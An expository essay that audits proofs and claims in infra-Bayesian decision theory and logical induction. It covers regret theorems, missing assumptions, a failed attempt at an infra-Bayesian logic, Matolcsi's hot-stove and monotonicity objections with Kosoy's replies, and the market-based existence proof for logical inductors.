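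3. Since π\* minimises the average, Avg(π\*) ≤ Avg(π′), and so Avg(π\*) tends to zero.
4. No term of the average is negative, so ζᵢReg(π\*, Λᵢ) ≤ Avg(π\*). Dividing by ζᵢ gives Reg(π\*, Λᵢ) ≤ Avg(π\*)/ζᵢ, which tends to zero for every i.

The bound in the last step is weaker for laws with small weights. For example, if a law has weight 0.01 and the average regret is 0.001, the regret under that law could be as high as 0.1.

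Appel and Kosoy's version is Proposition 12 in *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*. Their proof follows the same steps, with utilities instead of losses. Their one-sentence argument for the second step is correct. For the fourth, they write only that, "symmetrically", if the optimal policies fail to learn some hypothesis, the average can't tend to zero either. That is true only if the prior gives the hypothesis positive weight, but they specify only "a prior".

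The bird with two levers is a counterexample to the literal statement. Laws 1 and 2 form a learnable set, but a prior that puts all its weight on Law 1 makes "always B" optimal for every γ, and this policy has a regret of 0.20 under Law 2 however long the horizon is.

Appel and Kosoy probably took positive weights for granted. Their proof of Theorem 5, an analogue of Bayes' theorem earlier in the same post, divides by a hypothesis's weight on the grounds that it is nonzero. The statement of Theorem 5 doesn't include this assumption either, though it needs to. The theorem assumes that at least one hypothesis can be updated on the observation, but if the only such hypothesis has weight zero, the mixture cannot be updated. A careful reader can easily restore the missing assumption in both statements.

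David Matolcsi gave a clearer version in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which concludes that the guarantees proved so far are rather weak. He required a non-dogmatic prior, which gives every hypothesis a positive probability. He first proved that a family of policies learns a countable class if and only if its average regret tends to zero, which covers the second and fourth steps. The proof of the theorem about optimal policies then takes only a few lines.

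Matolcsi wrote this proof for ordinary environments and said the infra-Bayesian theorem has "the exact same proof". This is right because the argument uses only the facts that regret lies between 0 and 1 and that the average is a weighted sum, and both still hold when a law replaces an environment.

His appendix also proves that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. For each n, some family of policies learns the first n hypotheses. As γ approaches 1, the agent can switch to policies for larger n, slowly enough that its regret under each of the first n hypotheses stays below 1/n. Every hypothesis is eventually among the first n, so the agent's regret under it tends to zero.

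Matolcsi used this to show that the bird's problem is learnable with any number of levers and any countable set of such laws. The agent pulls the lever with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often. Murphy can make a good lever look better than it is for a while, but can't keep its average loss above the law's limit for long.

Gelb's version is Proposition 3 in the proof section for the third part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. In the same section, she also re-proved Proposition 5 of the 2020 sequence, which states that an optimal policy exists. She restricted both results to credal sets and broke the proof of Proposition 5 into several lemmas. She described her proof of Proposition 3 as explaining the second step in more detail, then arguing differently from the original. She too required a non-dogmatic prior.

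| | Proposition 12 (2020) | Matolcsi | Gelb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | General belief functions | Ordinary environments, extended to laws by remark | Laws built from credal sets |
| Every hypothesis has positive weight | Not stated | Stated | Stated |
| Average regret of a learning family tends to zero | One sentence | Full argument | Full argument |
| From the average back to each hypothesis | Asserted | Divides by the weight | Exchanges a limit and an infinite sum |

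Matolcsi and Gelb each stated the theorem correctly where the original had not, but neither presented the condition on the prior as a correction. In a capture-recapture estimate, both would be recorded as having found no faults.

### Three slips in the newer proofs

A close reading of Gelb's proof section turns up three slips, two of them little more than misprints. None of the three appears in any list of corrections by Gelb.

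Her Lemma 1 defines the distance between two infinite histories as d = γᵗ, where t is the time at which they first differ. With γ = 0.9, histories that first differ at time 3 are 0.729 apart. The proof relies on d being below a threshold δ exactly when t ≥ N + 1, where N is the largest whole number with γᴺ ≥ δ. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, N is 2. But the text has d ≥ N + 1 instead of t ≥ N + 1. Since d is never more than 1, this condition is almost never satisfied. Replacing d with t in those lines repairs the proof.

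Lemma 2 has a similar problem. Its proof needs the set of histories to be countable, but it uses the symbol for infinite histories, of which there are uncountably many. A policy chooses an action after each finite history, and there are only countably many of those, so changing the symbol to the one for finite histories fixes the proof.

The proof of Proposition 3 has a gap. Gelb assumes that a family of policies does not learn some law Λⱼ and concludes that the limit of its regret is greater than zero, but that limit may not exist. For example, a bird could always step on lever A when the whole-number part of 1/(1 − γ) is odd and on lever B when it is even. Under Law 2, its regret keeps switching between 0 and 0.20 as γ approaches 1. The bird doesn't learn Law 2, but its regret has no limit that Gelb could exchange with the infinite sum.

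The proof can be repaired without exchanging limits, so it doesn't need the dominated convergence theorem, which Gelb cites for the exchange. If the optimal policy's regret under Λⱼ does not tend to zero, there is some δ > 0 such that this regret is at least δ for values of γ arbitrarily close to 1. At those values the policy's average regret is at least ζⱼδ. The learning family's average regret eventually falls below ζⱼδ and stays there, so at some γ the learning family's policy does better on average, which contradicts the first policy's optimality.

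The same gap is in the proof section for Gelb's introduction to reinforcement learning, which treats ordinary environments. That proof starts from the correct definition of a limit that isn't zero but still exchanges the limits. Kosoy and Marcus Ogren had given Gelb feedback on a draft of the infra-Bayesian version. A reader who knows the theorem is true and has seen a simpler proof has little reason to check whether one limit exists.

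### The attempt to build a logic

The clearest failures came from a project that worked out the details of an idea Kosoy had sketched. The idea was that infra-Bayesianism could supply the meanings of sentences in a new formal logic. The logic's main use would be to measure how simple a hypothesis is, so that an agent could give simpler hypotheses more weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this by weighting computer programs by their length. Kosoy warned that the precise definitions might have holes, but was quite confident that the overall idea was sound.

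In the sketch, a predicate corresponds to a closed convex set of measures with total mass at most 1. "And" corresponds to the intersection of two such sets, and "or" to the smallest convex set containing both. Every logical symbol must correspond to a continuous map, so that a tiny change in the inputs never causes a jump in the output. Kosoy later added in notes that "and" and "for all" break this rule except on finite sets, and that there were probably ways to fix this.

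*Infra-Bayesian Logic* reports an attempt to find one, made during SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Kosoy contributed ideas and read drafts. The project first gave explicit counterexamples.

Joining the predicates "the number is 0.49" and "the number is 0.51" with "and" gives their intersection, which contains only the zero measure and so represents a contradiction. The same is true of 0.499 and 0.501, and of any closer pair on either side of 0.5. In the limit, both predicates become "the number is 0.5", so their intersection is that same predicate and no longer a contradiction.

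The example for "for all" is a line in the unit square that rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1/n). No single height y works for every x, so the result is again a contradiction. In the limit as n grows, the line is flat, and y = 0 works for every x.

The third counterexample concerns the pullback, a map that the notes in Kosoy's sketch do not mention. It translates a predicate on a function's outputs into one on its inputs. For x between −1 and 1, the function max(0, x) gives the output 1/n only for the input 1/n, but it gives the output 0 for every input from −1 to 0. So as 1/n approaches 0, the pullback of a predicate about the single output 1/n jumps from one point to a whole interval in the limit.

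The project then tried several repairs:

- Allowing discontinuous maps makes pullbacks unreliable. Pulling a predicate back through two functions one after the other can give a different result from pulling it back through their combination.
- Allowing only maps that are upper semicontinuous, a weaker form of continuity that "and" does satisfy, leads to the same problem.
- Widening each set of measures makes "and" continuous. But the distance between two outputs can then be larger than the distance between the inputs, and the framework the project was using forbids this.
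- Allowing distances to double at each step brings back the trouble with pullbacks. Halving a number between 0 and 1 and then doubling it leaves it unchanged, but pulling a predicate back through the two operations separately produces a larger set than the one it started with.

In the counterexample for the widened sets, the inputs are 1/2 apart and the outputs are at least 2/3 apart. The stretching factor is therefore at least 2/3 divided by 1/2, or 4/3, but the text gives it as at least 3/2. The conclusion still holds because 4/3 is also greater than 1.

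The surviving part is a first-order logic on finite sets, in which predicates cannot apply to other predicates. It covers every example in the post. The full version needs predicates about predicates, and the space of predicates is infinite even when the original set has only two members. The project could not determine whether the obstacle was technical or more fundamental. A later comment under the 2020 sequence mentions another class of infradistributions for which "and" is continuous, so the idea may still work in a different form.

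Kosoy had noticed before the project that "and" and "for all" were discontinuous. The project also found the problem with pullbacks and tested her guess that a repair was available. An overview at the level of Shimi's would probably have repeated the guess without testing it.

### Corrections to the 2020 posts

Appel and Kosoy also changed the theory themselves. A follow-up post, published before Shimi had finished his overview, replaced utilities between 0 and 1 with arbitrary bounded continuous functions. Several operations on infradistributions had not worked properly under the old definition, and Appel had spent a month trying to fix them before giving up on that definition.

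The new definition also removed the need for negative measures. The follow-up explains that the distance used in the theory captures the intended kind of convergence for ordinary measures, but not for measures with negative parts. With the change, the pair no longer had to clean up those details. The explanation in effect acknowledges a proof gap in the August posts, though not a false theorem. By the time of the 28-page redistillation, its writer thought the foundations had changed so much that re-explaining the old ones might not be worthwhile.

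In the comments under the posts, the reader was usually the one who was mistaken. One questioned a symbol in a definition and then remembered that it stood for Nirvana, an imaginary outcome with the highest possible reward. Another got stuck on a decision problem about a stranded hitchhiker because they assumed that a ruled-out case has infinite utility, when an ordinary update gives it zero. Someone summarising the theory for a newsletter changed a paragraph after learning that an equivalence between two kinds of hypothesis does not arise in ordinary Bayesianism. These exchanges kept errors out of later explanations but did not lead to any corrections in the posts.

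### The faults by kind

In the table, "original work" means the 2020 posts and Kosoy's sketch of the logic. The second column covers the explanations, the logic project and the discussion under the redistillation. It leaves out misprinted definitions, general complaints about notation and questions that readers withdrew.

| Fault | Original work | Re-expositions |
|---|---|---|
| False theorem | 3 | 0 |
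| Missing assumption | 2 | 0 |
| Proof gap | 1 | 7 |
| Overstated reading | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear step | 4 | 0 |

All three false theorems are continuity claims in the sketch of the logic. Outsiders reported five of the ten faults in the original work: the discontinuous pullback and the four unclear steps. Kosoy and Appel reported three themselves. Apparently nobody reported the two missing assumptions, although Matolcsi and Gelb each avoided one of them.

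The seven proof gaps in the second column do not mean the explanations are less reliable than the originals. Four are wrong symbols, wrong numbers or badly worded reasons, and they were found because the proofs are short enough to check line by line. None of these explainers re-proved the longest arguments in *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*. Proposition 9 there states that updating a valid hypothesis produces another valid hypothesis. One of its conditions needs a six-part proof, and the post calls another "hellishly hard".

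## What did explainers find about what infra-Bayesian theorems guarantee?

A theorem can be true and still guarantee less than its readers expect. The summary at the top of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction describes infra-Bayesianism as building on imprecise probability to "solve" non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described the problem more narrowly, as how to analyse learning algorithms when one can't assume that the environment is in the hypothesis class.

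The learning theorems are about regret, which tends to zero under every law in a learnable set. David Matolcsi asked what this implies about an agent's behaviour in an environment it cannot fully describe. His examples in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* show that the theory improves on classical guarantees in some cases but not others.

### A policy that fails on one sequence

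Matolcsi started with ordinary learning theory. In each round an agent plays X, which has a loss of 0, or Y, which has a loss of 1, and then observes a 0 or a 1. All its hypotheses are bandits, environments in which the probabilities of the observations depend only on the latest action. The agent should obviously always play X. But suppose it plays Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches permanently to X at the first deviation.

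If the observations come from a fair coin, the pattern survives k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ. The agent plays Y about twice on average, so its regret is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2).

With γ = 0.999999, the regret is about 0.000002. No other bandit makes the regret much larger, so the policy learns the whole class. But in an environment that alternates, the agent plays Y forever and has a regret of 1, the highest possible. Theorems about bandits don't rule this out, because the alternating environment isn't a bandit.

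Matolcsi made two small mistakes here. He called the fair coin the worst bandit for this policy, but a coin that gives 0 with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, raises the expected number of bad rounds from 2 to about 2.15. He also described a version of the policy that was supposed to fail even when the alternating sequence contains a little noise. It plays Y as long as the first n observations include at most √n immediate repeats. If noise flips 1% of the observations, about 2% will be repeats. The number of repeats exceeds √n after roughly 2,500 rounds, and the agent goes back to X. A limit of n/10 repeats would work, because at least half of a bandit's observations are repeats on average.

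The failure mode can also survive when laws replace environments. Suppose the agent now loses 10 each time it observes a 1, in addition to what it loses from its action. If Murphy can show anything, the alternating pattern makes the agent lose 6 per round on average, 5 from the observations and 1 from playing Y, while showing a 1 every time makes it lose 10. Murphy therefore never uses the pattern, and the policy has almost no regret. If the law keeps the probability of a 1 below 0.99, Murphy can't sustain the pattern for long, and Matolcsi's bound on the regret is about 0.0002 for γ = 0.999999.

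This argument requires that the agent's actions not affect the observations, which Matolcsi assumed about the true environment but not about the laws. In a bandit where X always produces the observation 1 and Y always produces 0, playing Y every time loses 1 per round. Matolcsi's agent sees two zeros in a row, switches to X and loses 10 in every later round. His example works if the class contains only laws under which the action doesn't affect what the agent sees.

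### The square-free sequence

Infra-Bayesianism does better when a law can describe part of a pattern. A whole number is square-free if no perfect square other than 1 divides it, as with 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. Matolcsi considered an environment that shows a 1 in rounds whose number is square-free and a 0 in all others. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't follow this sequence for long, so a classical agent whose hypotheses are all such machines can fail on it.

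One simple law requires Murphy to show a 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the other rounds open. Two thirds of the rounds are open, so the agent loses 6.67 per round if Murphy shows a 1 in all of them. The square-free sequence has a 1 in a fraction 6/π² of the rounds, which gives a loss of 6.08 per round. If the agent responds to this sequence by always playing Y, its total loss is 7.08 per round. Murphy would therefore produce the sequence, and the policy would have a regret of about 0.41 under this law. A policy that learns the law can't fail in this way.

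The protection depends on which laws the agent considers. Extending Matolcsi's calculation gives the largest share of rounds in which an agent could play Y on the square-free sequence without having any regret under each law:

| Rounds that must show 0 | Worst-case loss of always playing X | Largest share of rounds on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 7.50 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 6.67 | 59% |
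| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 6.40 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 6.27 | 19% |

The law about multiples of 4 gives no protection, and the law Matolcsi used still lets the agent play Y more than half the time. But if an agent learns every law of this kind, with any number of squares, the share of the time it plays Y must tend to zero as the horizon grows. This guarantee is stronger than the one Matolcsi stated.

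Choosing the best policy for a given prior doesn't prevent every failure either. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a message in Morse code promising 1,000 zeros if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. When the promise fails, a new message appears with a request to continue until round 10,000. Some priors give so much weight to hypotheses in which the messages are true that the agent keeps obeying. He calculates that it obeys for (ln 5)/9, or about 18%, of its expected lifespan of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so his conclusion that it plays Y "for most of its life" is an overstatement.

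An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior can fall for the same messages. It reasons that if Murphy were free to choose, Murphy would have shown more ones, so some law must be forcing Murphy to send messages and keep its promises. A more natural prior might help. Solomonoff induction favours sequences that short programs can produce. Matolcsi cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that it learns that every even-numbered bit is 0, even when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. It was an open question whether it would also learn that the even-numbered bits are 0 with probability 80%.

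### The hot stove

Matolcsi's best-known objection is a story about an agent that has learned only that a hot stove always burns its hand. It attributes everything else that happens to a malevolent Murphy. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburnt hand, so the agent concludes that this can't be a trick. It has no plan for such good luck and may touch the stove.

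Suppose a burn adds 1 to an agent's loss and a rainy day adds 10. The agent's only law is that touching the stove burns it, and Murphy chooses the weather. The benchmark is then the worst-case loss of 10 per day. If one day in five is sunny, an agent that never touches the stove loses 8 per day on average, and one that touches it every day loses 9. Both do better than the benchmark, so a regret bound doesn't rule out either. Likewise, lever B had no regret even when lever A was better.

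Matolcsi admitted that the story was somewhat unfair. A law that explained most of the good luck would restore the guarantee, as the law about 4 and 9 did. He considered laws under which everything apart from the stove causes an average loss of at most c, but couldn't see how to define the average. A law about every block of 100 rounds fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A law about the agent's whole discounted life would have to depend on γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. For example, suppose the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. With γ = 0.999999, the agent would need 500,000 burns to find out, about half its life.

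There seems to be another way to define the average. A law can require that from some round N onwards, the average cost so far never exceeds c. This law doesn't mention γ, and the worst-case loss tends to c as γ approaches 1. Ever longer spells don't break such a law. In the coin sequence with doubling runs, for example, tails never make up more than two thirds of the flips so far. If the average cost of the weather settles at 8, a law with c just above 8 leaves the agent little room to touch the stove. But the law requires a running total, which can't be kept with finitely many states, so Kosoy's theorem that certain finite-state laws are learnable doesn't cover it.

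### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy disagreed with Matolcsi's interpretation of the story. She argued that the agent touches the stove to test hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good. Any agent that learns has to explore in this way, and she thought it looked foolish in the stove example only because everyone already knows the answer. Early experimenters with chemicals may have looked foolish too, but their work led to fertilisers and medicines.

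She also thought it natural to assume that some prior over hypotheses is both rich and computationally tractable, since simple deep learning algorithms already work in many domains. She also suggested that an agent might consider far more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, as people seem to do.

Matolcsi replied that his agent had already burned its hand many times, so it was no longer exploring. He accepted that the problem might be unavoidable, but still found it strange that good weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would avoid a stove it knew was hot.

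Kosoy then conceded that a regret bound does not imply that the agent avoids the stove, but she expected a natural algorithm to avoid it anyway. She had in mind an infra-Bayesian version of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that acts on optimistic but plausible estimates. This version would occasionally pick a hypothesis that fits the observations and follow that hypothesis's best policy. If that policy was itself reasonable, the agent would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made touching it worthwhile.

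To make "reasonable" precise, she proposed a requirement stronger than low regret. A policy is robustly optimal for a hypothesis if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added. The agent would have to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis, or for hypotheses that get closer and closer to the true one.

She later withdrew the proposal, writing that it "makes no sense". Two laws can both be true if one is a more detailed version of the other, which she called a refinement, and there may be no policy optimal for both. She considered requiring convergence to a robustly optimal policy for some refinement of the true law, with low regret as a separate condition, but her own example shows why that is too weak.

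The example has two observations and two actions. Observation p costs 0 and q costs 1, while action a costs 0 and b costs 0.1. The law allows Murphy to do anything. Compare two policies:

- Always take a. Murphy's best response is to show q every time, so the worst-case loss is 1 per round.
- Take a, except take b after seeing p. The worst-case loss is still 1, because showing p saves the agent 1 and costs it only 0.1 in return.

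Both policies are optimal, but only the first is robustly optimal. With noise, p sometimes appears by accident, and the second policy then loses 0.1 without gaining anything. However, the second policy is robustly optimal for a refinement of the law in which taking b after p makes another p appear instead of q. The weaker requirement therefore allows the second policy, even if the actions in fact have no effect.

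Kosoy doesn't specify whether the agent takes b once after seeing p or for the rest of its life. The example works only if the agent takes it once. If the agent took b forever, Murphy could show p in the first round and gain an extra 0.1 in every later round, which would be worth it for any γ above 10/11.

She next considered a law under which the agent's actions do not affect its observations. Always taking action a is then the only robustly optimal policy under any refinement. But to express this law in her framework, she would have to hide some information from Murphy, and she wasn't sure that the requirement would remain consistent. She guessed that it would if the agent could randomise in a way Murphy never sees, but this might prevent the theory from handling Newcomb's problem.

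She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. With a rich enough prior, there is always some possible benefit to touching it, so the agent can never be certain that there is none. If the agent had a perfect model of the world, it would avoid the stove, but then it would never be surprised by good luck.

Matolcsi was right about what the theorem guarantees, and Kosoy's example supports him. If p appears in half of the rounds, her second policy loses 0.05 per round forever. This differs from exploration, which has to become rare. Kosoy showed that the obvious stronger requirement is inconsistent, but she did not prove that a natural algorithm avoids the stove.

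### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's second objection was about which goals an infra-Bayesian agent can have. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that are part of the universe they reason about, an agent values the universe according to which computations run in it. A consequence, called the monotonicity principle, is that the agent can only act as if no event had negative value, so it would accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for an ice cream.

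In April 2023, Matolcsi argued that the problem also affects ordinary infra-Bayesianism. He said the argument needed only one moral assumption, that the badness of identical suffering grows more slowly than the number of copies. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about places it has not observed, so it assumes they already contain vast numbers of suffering people. If the badness of n copies is √n and a million already exist, one more adds only 0.0005. The agent does not assume unobserved ice creams exist, because they would be good. An ice cream worth 0.01 therefore outweighs the extra suffering.

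Kosoy replied that the conclusion also requires Knightian uncertainty broad enough to allow anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties, but nobody knows whether the assumption is necessary. An ordinary law can allow less. For example, if it allows at most three other copies, a fourth adds 2 − √3, or about 0.27, and the agent refuses the ice cream. Matolcsi's argument therefore works once the assumption he left out is added.

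Kosoy acknowledged that the principle is a serious problem for physicalism itself. One possible defence was that in a finite universe, creating suffering uses resources that could have created happiness. Matolcsi answered that the agent might still enslave people now to reach more of the universe later. Kosoy noted elsewhere that the principle also rules out zero-sum goals, since a loss function and its negative can both be monotonic only if the function is constant. Two physicalist AIs set to debate each other would therefore cooperate.

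Another reader objected to worst-case reasoning more generally. Random changes usually make a city or a human body worse, so pessimism is sensible there, but random damage improves a minefield because it destroys some of the mines. The reader suggested that Murphy should push the world towards randomness instead of the worst outcome, but didn't work out what this would do to the theorems.

### A mostly critical review

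Matolcsi had published a broader review in February 2023, at the end of a fellowship of about three and a half months. He found few results about infra-Bayesian agents that researchers couldn't already prove about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. The theory did not address traps or the huge amount of data that a general agent needs. It helped with non-realizability, but he could not tell how much. He advised newcomers to try the problems themselves before spending months on the formalism.

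He was more positive about how the theory handled Newcomb's problem, but a commenter objected. The method gives infinite utility to outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, so Murphy never chooses them. The commenter thought this simply built the desired answer into the method. Kosoy replied that a more general version of the theory does not need the trick. She added that infra-Bayesian agents, unlike classical learners, provably learn to get the best reward in repeated versions of such problems, as long as the environment is pseudocausal.

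In the same reply, Kosoy suggested that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in a version with transparent boxes and no noise, and cited physicalism in support. Her spouse then pointed out that she had misdescribed her own theory, and she posted a correction. In a simple repeated version of that problem, a physicalist agent takes only one box.

### Why does regret have three layers?

Brittany Gelb's explanation, which followed the theory more closely, led readers to question the definition of regret. Gelb gives each law a probability and averages the agent's regret over the laws. One commenter pointed out that this stacks three layers of uncertainty: probabilities over laws, worst cases within each law, and probabilities within each worst case. Why should the agent be able to assign probabilities to the laws but not inside a law?

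Kosoy answered that the average measures how far the agent falls short of one that knows the true law from the start. The average is optional, and her papers instead bound the worst regret over all laws. The commenter asked how anyone could justify assigning probabilities to laws when the complete truth is not among the hypotheses. Kosoy replied that the set of hypotheses probably contains a law that is true but incomplete. One could start with a prior over hypotheses that are too complex to use, and replace each hypothesis with a simpler law that it satisfies.

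Pathak had expected credal sets to have a different role. He suggested keeping ordinary regret R(π, e) for each environment e and using a credal set C of distributions over environments:

max over ζ in C of the expected value of R(π, e) when e has distribution ζ.

This is the worst ordinary regret if C contains every distribution, and Bayesian regret if C contains only one. The definition is simpler, but Kosoy replied that it does not address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed that he had lost sight of the original goal.

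The bird with two levers shows the difference. Suppose lever A's probability of giving nothing is 0.30 in some rounds and 0.45 in others, and a fair coin decides which. Lever B's probability is still 0.40. A bird that knew the order of the rounds would lose 0.35 on average, but a bird that can't predict it does best by always stepping on A, which loses 0.375. Its expected ordinary regret is therefore at least 0.025 however long it lives. Under Law 1, always stepping on B gives the bird zero infra-Bayesian regret, because it does not have to predict the order.

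Another reader found a mistake in Gelb's description of the set of policies as a subset of all ways to assign an action to each history. A policy doesn't need an action for a history it can never reach, so many assignments describe the same policy. The reply agreed that Gelb should have treated these assignments as equivalent instead of taking a subset.

### Did later papers close the gaps?

Matolcsi mentioned in his post that Kosoy had unpublished regret bounds for bandits with credal sets. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) studies bandits whose levers each have a fixed but unknown credal set. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper on robust decision making extends a general theory of regret bounds to the infra-Bayesian setting, though its bounds are looser than the classical ones. An agent designer can use such bounds to learn how quickly regret shrinks, which Matolcsi's argument about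 limits does not show.

None of this solves the hot stove problem, because these papers, like Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper on computation, measure regret against the worst case that a hypothesis allows. Aryal and colleagues compared their agents with classical ones on worst-case robustness, which the theory is designed to provide. That comparison can't show how much an agent loses when the world is better than the worst case its hypotheses allow. These papers also don't address physicalism or the monotonicity principle.

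### The faults by kind

This table counts the faults discussed here, leaving out misprints and the proposals and remarks that Kosoy withdrew or corrected. "Original work" covers the 2020 introduction and Kosoy's side of the exchange about the stove. "Explanations" covers Matolcsi's and Gelb's posts.

| Fault | Original work | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| False theorem | 0 | 0 |
| Missing assumption | 0 | 2 |
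| Proof gap | 0 | 3 |
| Overstated reading | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear step | 1 | 1 |

The 2020 summary of the original work overstates the results with the word "solve", and Matolcsi's examples are the evidence against it. Kosoy pointed out the missing assumption in the monotonicity argument, and Gelb's readers raised the mistake about policies and the unclear reason for the definition of regret. The other five faults, four of them in Matolcsi's post, do not come up in his exchange with Kosoy. They became visible only when someone worked through the examples with numbers.

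## What have explanations of logical induction turned up?

A reasoner can have every relevant fact and still lack the time to work out what follows. For example, someone may know that a program prints the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it will print "odd" or "even". Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so a perfect Bayesian is as sure of every mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a criterion for good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty and proved that an algorithm can meet it.

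### A market in sentences

The criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its current prices. A deductive process releases proved sentences day by day. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. Each strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far into a number of shares to buy or sell. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

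A world makes every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes true everything the process has released by then. Let Vₙ(w) be the value in world w of all the cash and shares a trader has accumulated by day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

{Vₙ(w) : n is any day and w is plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

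Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50¢ forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the most the trader ever stands to lose in any plausible world is the $4.50 it spent over the first nine days. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead in every plausible world, and its gains keep growing, so it exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues derived many properties from this one criterion. Prices converge, and their limits form a coherent probability distribution. If a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long its proof is.

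### How to set the prices

The existence proof combines all the efficiently computable traders into one and then sets prices that this combined trader can't exploit. One trader joins each day, and the kth gets a total weight of 1/2ᵏ, split among copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.

The budgets stop a reckless trader's losses from swamping a clever trader's gains. Suppose a copy with a budget of $1 has already lost 80¢ and wants to buy a share at 50¢. It could lose 50¢ on that share but has only 20¢ left, so the construction scales the purchase down to 0.4 of a share.

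On day 2 the combined trader has two members. At a price of p dollars for some sentence, let trader 1 buy 2(0.8 − p) shares and trader 2 buy 4(0.5 − p), where a negative number means selling. Neither comes near its smallest budget, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and the combined trader buys

(0.8 − p) + (0.5 − p) = 1.3 − 2p shares.

| Price | Combined trade | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
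| 40¢ | Buys 0.5 | 30¢ |
| 50¢ | Buys 0.3 | 15¢ |
| 65¢ | None | 0¢ |
| 80¢ | Sells 0.3 | 24¢ |
| 90¢ | Sells 0.5 | 45¢ |

At 65¢ the two traders' weighted orders cancel out, because trader 1 buys 0.3 of a share and trader 2, which has half the weight, sells 0.6. The algorithm doesn't need this exact balance. On day n it searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. On day 2 that limit is 25¢, so 50¢, 65¢ and 80¢ would all work.

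With many sentences, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem is applied to a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader buys and lowers it by the number it sells, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. If the trader's formulas are continuous, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain anything.

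Continuity matters because of sentences such as "my price today is below 50¢". A trader that buys this sentence below 50¢ and sells it otherwise trades at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must trade nothing at some price in between.

The combined trader's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If some member exploited the market, so would one of its budgeted copies. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the other copies together, so its total gain would also be unlimited, contradicting the $1 bound.

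### What the fifth version still contains

The paper's fifth version, from December 2020, still has at least two small proof gaps, neither of which undermines the main theorem.

The theorem covers any deductive process, including one that releases a contradiction. After the contradiction no world is plausible, so the budgeting formula takes a minimum over an empty set, which has none. The theorem still holds trivially in this case, because no further values enter the set that defines exploitation, and so no trader can exploit any market. Garrabrant and colleagues assume consistency when they derive the properties of logical inductors, but not in the existence proof.

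The second gap concerns which sentences need a price. The proof prices only the sentences a strategy trades, and finds these by listing every sentence in the strategy's formula. But the amount a strategy buys of one sentence can depend on the price of another, so the list can include sentences the strategy doesn't trade, though pricing them does no harm.

There are also misprints. In the proof that the limiting prices are coherent, one line has the value of "not both φ and ψ" instead of "φ or ψ", and the two differ when both sentences are false. The next line has the correct expression.

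### Three guides and their slips

One of several guides to the paper, written for readers without much mathematical training, sketches the arguments for the main properties of logical inductors. Two of the sketches have the trades backwards. To show that prices converge, the writer has a trader buy at the high points of an oscillation and sell at the low points, which loses money. To show that the prices of two exclusive and exhaustive sentences eventually add up to $1, the writer has the trader buy both when they cost too much and sell both when they cost too little.

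A more serious gap is in the argument about sequences of theorems. The writer's trader buys the nth theorem on day n at some price below $1 and collects the difference when the proof arrives. In the guide's example, the first proof is one character long, each later proof is ten times as long as the one before, and the process proves everything provable in n characters by day n. If every theorem costs 90¢, the trader has spent $900 by day 1,000, but only four of its shares have paid off. In the worst plausible world it is $896 down, and this loss grows without limit, so by the paper's definition the trader doesn't exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided the problem by having the trader wait until one theorem is settled before it buys another. It then trades very rarely but never has more than $1 at risk.

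Another guide, for software engineers, includes a working Python implementation. In its example, a trader buys a token of "Socrates is a man" when the price is below about 80¢, and the program finds a price of 80¢, at which the trader buys nothing. To write the program, its author had to decide which sentences to price, and chose both the traded sentences and those whose prices are used in the formulas. This deals with the second gap in the paper.

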